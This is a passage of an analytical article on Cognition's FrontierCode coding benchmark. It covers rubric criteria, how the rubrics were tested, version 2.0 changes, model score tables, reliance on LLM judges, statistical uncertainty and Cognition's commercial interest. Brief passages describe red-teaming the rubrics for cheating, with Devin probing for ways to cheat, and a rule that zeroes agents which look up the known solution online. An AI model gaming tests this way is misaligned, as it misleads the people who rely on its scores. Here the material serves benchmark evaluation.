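              << "Few projects need to do this.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

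```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Few projects need to do this.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so both would pass a test that checks the output. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first version would send the whole warning there, while the second would split it between the file and the screen. The criterion is blocking, so the second version scores zero.

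The maintainer's objection is reasonable, because the new function was meant to handle warnings in one place. A test could check for the fault by redirecting `LOG_WARNING` to a file and looking for the complete message. That would measure how well the code works after a change, as MaintainBench does, and would not rely on an LLM to judge style.

The penalty is more debatable. The faulty version gets the same score as code that doesn't compile, although a reviewer could probably get it fixed with one comment. In a Hacker News discussion started by streamer45, one commenter suggested having an LLM act as a reviewer and measuring how much help each model needs to reach a good result. swyx, a member of the FrontierCode team, replied that this would be harder to automate and that Cognition is trying to build agents that work without supervision. A score of zero therefore suits a test of unsupervised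 work, but it probably understates how useful a model is to someone who reviews its code.

### How the maintainers tested their rubrics

A rubric is harder to check than a set of tests because it has to rank working solutions by quality as well as separate them from broken ones. Cognition therefore had each task's author explain every criterion in writing and then try to make the rubric fail.

To look for false positives, the author acted as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. In the example with capital letters, such a solution might be a function that handles "Ana" and "ana" but no other name. If it passed, the tests would need more names. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, also looked for ways to cheat.

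To look for false negatives, the author wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference. If it failed, the rubric was too rigid. For instance, a scope limit of 30 lines would have to go up if a good alternative needed 40.

The author then calibrated the rubric by writing four solutions meant to cover the range from 0 to 100%. If the intended scores were 0, 40, 70 and 100%, for example, the weights in the table above couldn't produce the 40%, so the author would have to move some weight from the blocking criteria to the others. Calibration can also show that a rubric gives nearly every working solution the same score.

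An experienced contributor reviewed each task, often several times, before a researcher at the company made a final check with the task's author. Reviewers could send a task back at any stage. The researchers also solved a random selection of tasks themselves to check whether the instructions were clear and the grading was fair.

These steps should remove many obvious faults. But the person who wrote the rubric also wrote the solutions used to calibrate it, so agreement between the two is only modest evidence that the rubric is sound. Models may make mistakes that the rubric's writer didn't anticipate. The researchers' own attempts are a stronger check, because someone who hasn't seen the rubric might satisfy the request in an unexpected way.

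### Changes in versions 1.1 and 2.0

The tasks come from public projects, so an agent with internet access might find the original fix online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the second version allows agents to use the internet for legitimate purposes but gives a run zero if it is flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, was a larger revision. Its tasks come from 55% more projects (about 56, if the comparison is with the original 36) and include more kinds of work, such as security fixes and performance improvements. The reference solutions edit 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger.

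There are also 43% more blocking criteria. This alone could lower scores considerably, since a change has to meet all of them. If a model had a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would pass 70% of tasks with seven criteria and 60% of tasks with ten. Real criteria are not independent, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

#### Thoroughness

Some criteria in version 2.0 test thoroughness, meaning whether the agent meets unstated requirements that it could infer from the request and the code. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

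Cognition contrasts this with a task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work. In that task, the agent has to write a faster version of a Python library. The instructions list the features the agent can leave out and describe how the hidden grader measures speed. An agent can do well by following such instructions carefully, but many real requests are much vaguer.

Grading unstated requirements can easily become unfair, as it did in SWE-bench Verified, where solutions sometimes had to use an arbitrary function name that nobody could infer. FrontierCode's requirements should be ones that a good programmer could infer, though whether a particular criterion meets that standard is a matter of judgement.

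Thoroughness can also conflict with the limits on scope. To fix the second bug, an agent has to edit code that the request didn't mention, but if it edits too much of such code, it can fail for exceeding the scope. Human contributors face the same problem, but they can ask the maintainer.

#### Reference solutions that differ from the merged code

In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, up from 60% in version 1.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Cognition reports that its reviews often found subtle faults in the merged code. In one case, an agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers after a person confirmed it.

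The benchmark's standard is therefore often higher than the one the projects applied. This fits METR's study, in which maintainers often refused human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Some of the differences may have other causes, such as combining several pull requests into one task. Still, a failing score doesn't always mean the project would have rejected the code.

### Scores on the two versions

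At the launch in June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three sets of version 1.0, with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second on Diamond with 6.3%, but used as little as a quarter of the tokens (the units of text that models process) that Opus 4.8 used. Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model, scored 37% on Extended, 16% on Main and 3.8% on Diamond.

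Cognition's October post gives scores for eight newer models. The figures for version 1.1 are for the Main set.

| Model | Version 1.1 (%) | Version 2.0 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
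| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

The eight scores span about 11 points on version 1.1 and 28 points on version 2.0. The top two models each scored about 10 points lower on version 2.0, while the others scored 19 to 27 points lower. Version 2.0 is more useful for choosing a model because it separates the top two from the rest much more clearly, but the wider spread doesn't prove that its scores reflect maintainers' decisions more accurately.

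Since the score cannot exceed the pass rate, Claude Opus 5.5 must have met every blocking criterion in at least 45.5% of its attempts. That result is hard to judge by human standards because the launch post for version 1.0 includes no scores for human contributors, and a skilled programmer new to a project might also miss many of its maintainer's unstated preferences.

### The 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro

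Cognition's main figure supporting FrontierCode's accuracy is 81%, but its launch post describes that figure in two ways. Cognition first claims that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, and later that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. Misclassifications also include false negatives, so the two figures would usually differ.

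Suppose SWE-bench Pro grades 100 bad solutions and 100 good ones, accepting 20 of the bad and rejecting 20 of the good. A benchmark with an 81% lower false positive rate and the same false negative rate would accept about 4 bad solutions and still reject 20 good ones. Total errors would fall from 40 to 24, a reduction of only 40%.

Cognition also compared FrontierCode with a weak benchmark, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro showed. Cognition based the figure on an analysis of agents' attempts, but the post doesn't explain who decided which solutions were actually good. If the company's researchers judged them by the standards in their own rubrics, FrontierCode would have had an advantage. The careful checking of each task makes a large improvement believable, but its size is uncertain.

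### Agreement between the LLM judges and maintainers

According to swyx's comments in the thread by streamer45, the first version has about 3,000 criteria, and LLM judges assess roughly 60% of them. A maintainer validated every criterion, but this doesn't show that the judges apply the criteria as the maintainers would.

An LLM judge's errors matter most for blocking criteria, because a solution that fails one gets zero. Suppose a judge assesses four blocking criteria for a task and wrongly fails 5% of good solutions on each. If the errors are independent, about 19% of good solutions will get zero. With the same error on a non-blocking criterion, a solution would lose only that criterion's weight. Cognition did not state in its launch post how many blocking criteria depend on LLM judges. Judges can also change their verdicts because of comments or names that don't affect how the code works,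 and a strict threshold can turn a small change in a judge's score into a failure.

A study like METR's could supply the missing evidence. Maintainers would review a sample of passing and failing solutions without knowing FrontierCode's results or who wrote the code. Researchers would then compare the maintainers' decisions with those results. Including maintainers who did not write the rubrics would also show how much each score depends on one person's taste.

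### Small differences between models

In version 1.0, Cognition ran each model five times at every effort setting, averaged the five results, and reported the setting with the highest average. In comments, swyx calls this pass@5, but an average over five runs is not the usual pass@k measure.

The charts had no error bars. When a commenter asked why, swyx answered that reasonable confidence intervals would need 50 or more runs, and added that each of the 50 Diamond tasks has 20 to 40 criteria. But having many criteria per task does little to make up for having only 50 tasks, because one blocking failure sets the whole score to zero. More runs would not solve this either, because they would repeat the same tasks.

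If the 100 Main tasks are treated as a sample of the work an agent might do, a score near 50% could have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Two models that attempt the same tasks are easier to compare than this suggests, because a hard task lowers both scores. But Claude Opus 5.5's 1.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1 is still too small to establish which is better.

Reporting each model's best setting also biases the scores upward, because the best result is partly luck. Suppose a model's true score is 10% at every setting and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The best of two settings will average about 11.1%, and the best of five about 12.3%, so a model with more settings gets an advantage. In the thread by streamer45, swyx wrote that internal checks had found no meaningful effect on the rankings, but gave no figures. Another commenter noticed that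 Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 8.2% at low effort and 5.9% at medium effort, a difference that could easily be noise.

The scores also depend on the agent software that runs each model. OpenAI's models ran in Codex and Anthropic's ran in Claude Code. This resembles how many customers use the models, but it means the benchmark compares combinations of model and agent software.

### Private tasks

Cognition said in June that it had no current plans to publish the tasks because it wanted to avoid contamination. It offered to evaluate any developer's model instead. On Hacker News, however, swyx answered "yep" when asked whether the tasks would become public.

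Secrecy only partly prevents contamination, because the projects and their past pull requests are already public. Some reference solutions differ from the merged code, which helps because a model that has memorised the original fix may still fail the rubric.

The drawback is that outsiders can't inspect most of FrontierCode's criteria. Independent engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tasks and tests, but they can examine only the published examples from FrontierCode. Giving a few outside reviewers confidential access would allow similar checks without publishing the tasks online.

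### Cognition's own models

Cognition sells coding agents and trains its own models, so it has a commercial interest in the rankings. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) used FrontierCode 1.1 to promote a new model. SWE-2 scored 50.0%, 0.9 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and 3.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra, and it cost 64% less than Claude Fable 5.1.

Less than seven weeks later, on version 2.0, SWE-2 was 18.9 points behind GPT-6 Astra and had fallen from third to sixth among the eight models. SWE-2 had already trailed GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4 in September, when it scored 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%.

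Most of SWE-2's drop on version 2.0 seems to reflect a weakness that it shares with Kimi K3, the model that Cognition trained further to build it. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 points on version 2.0, so the benefit of the further training carried over to the new tasks. This makes it less likely that SWE-2 had become too specialised in tasks like those in version 1.1.

Cognition published a ranking that made its own model look worse, which is some evidence against deliberate favouritism. But its researchers can study tasks and rubrics that its competitors cannot see. In June, swyx hoped that an outside organisation would run the benchmark on its own systems. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode scores, but it takes them from Cognition's leaderboard data, so its listing is not an independent test.
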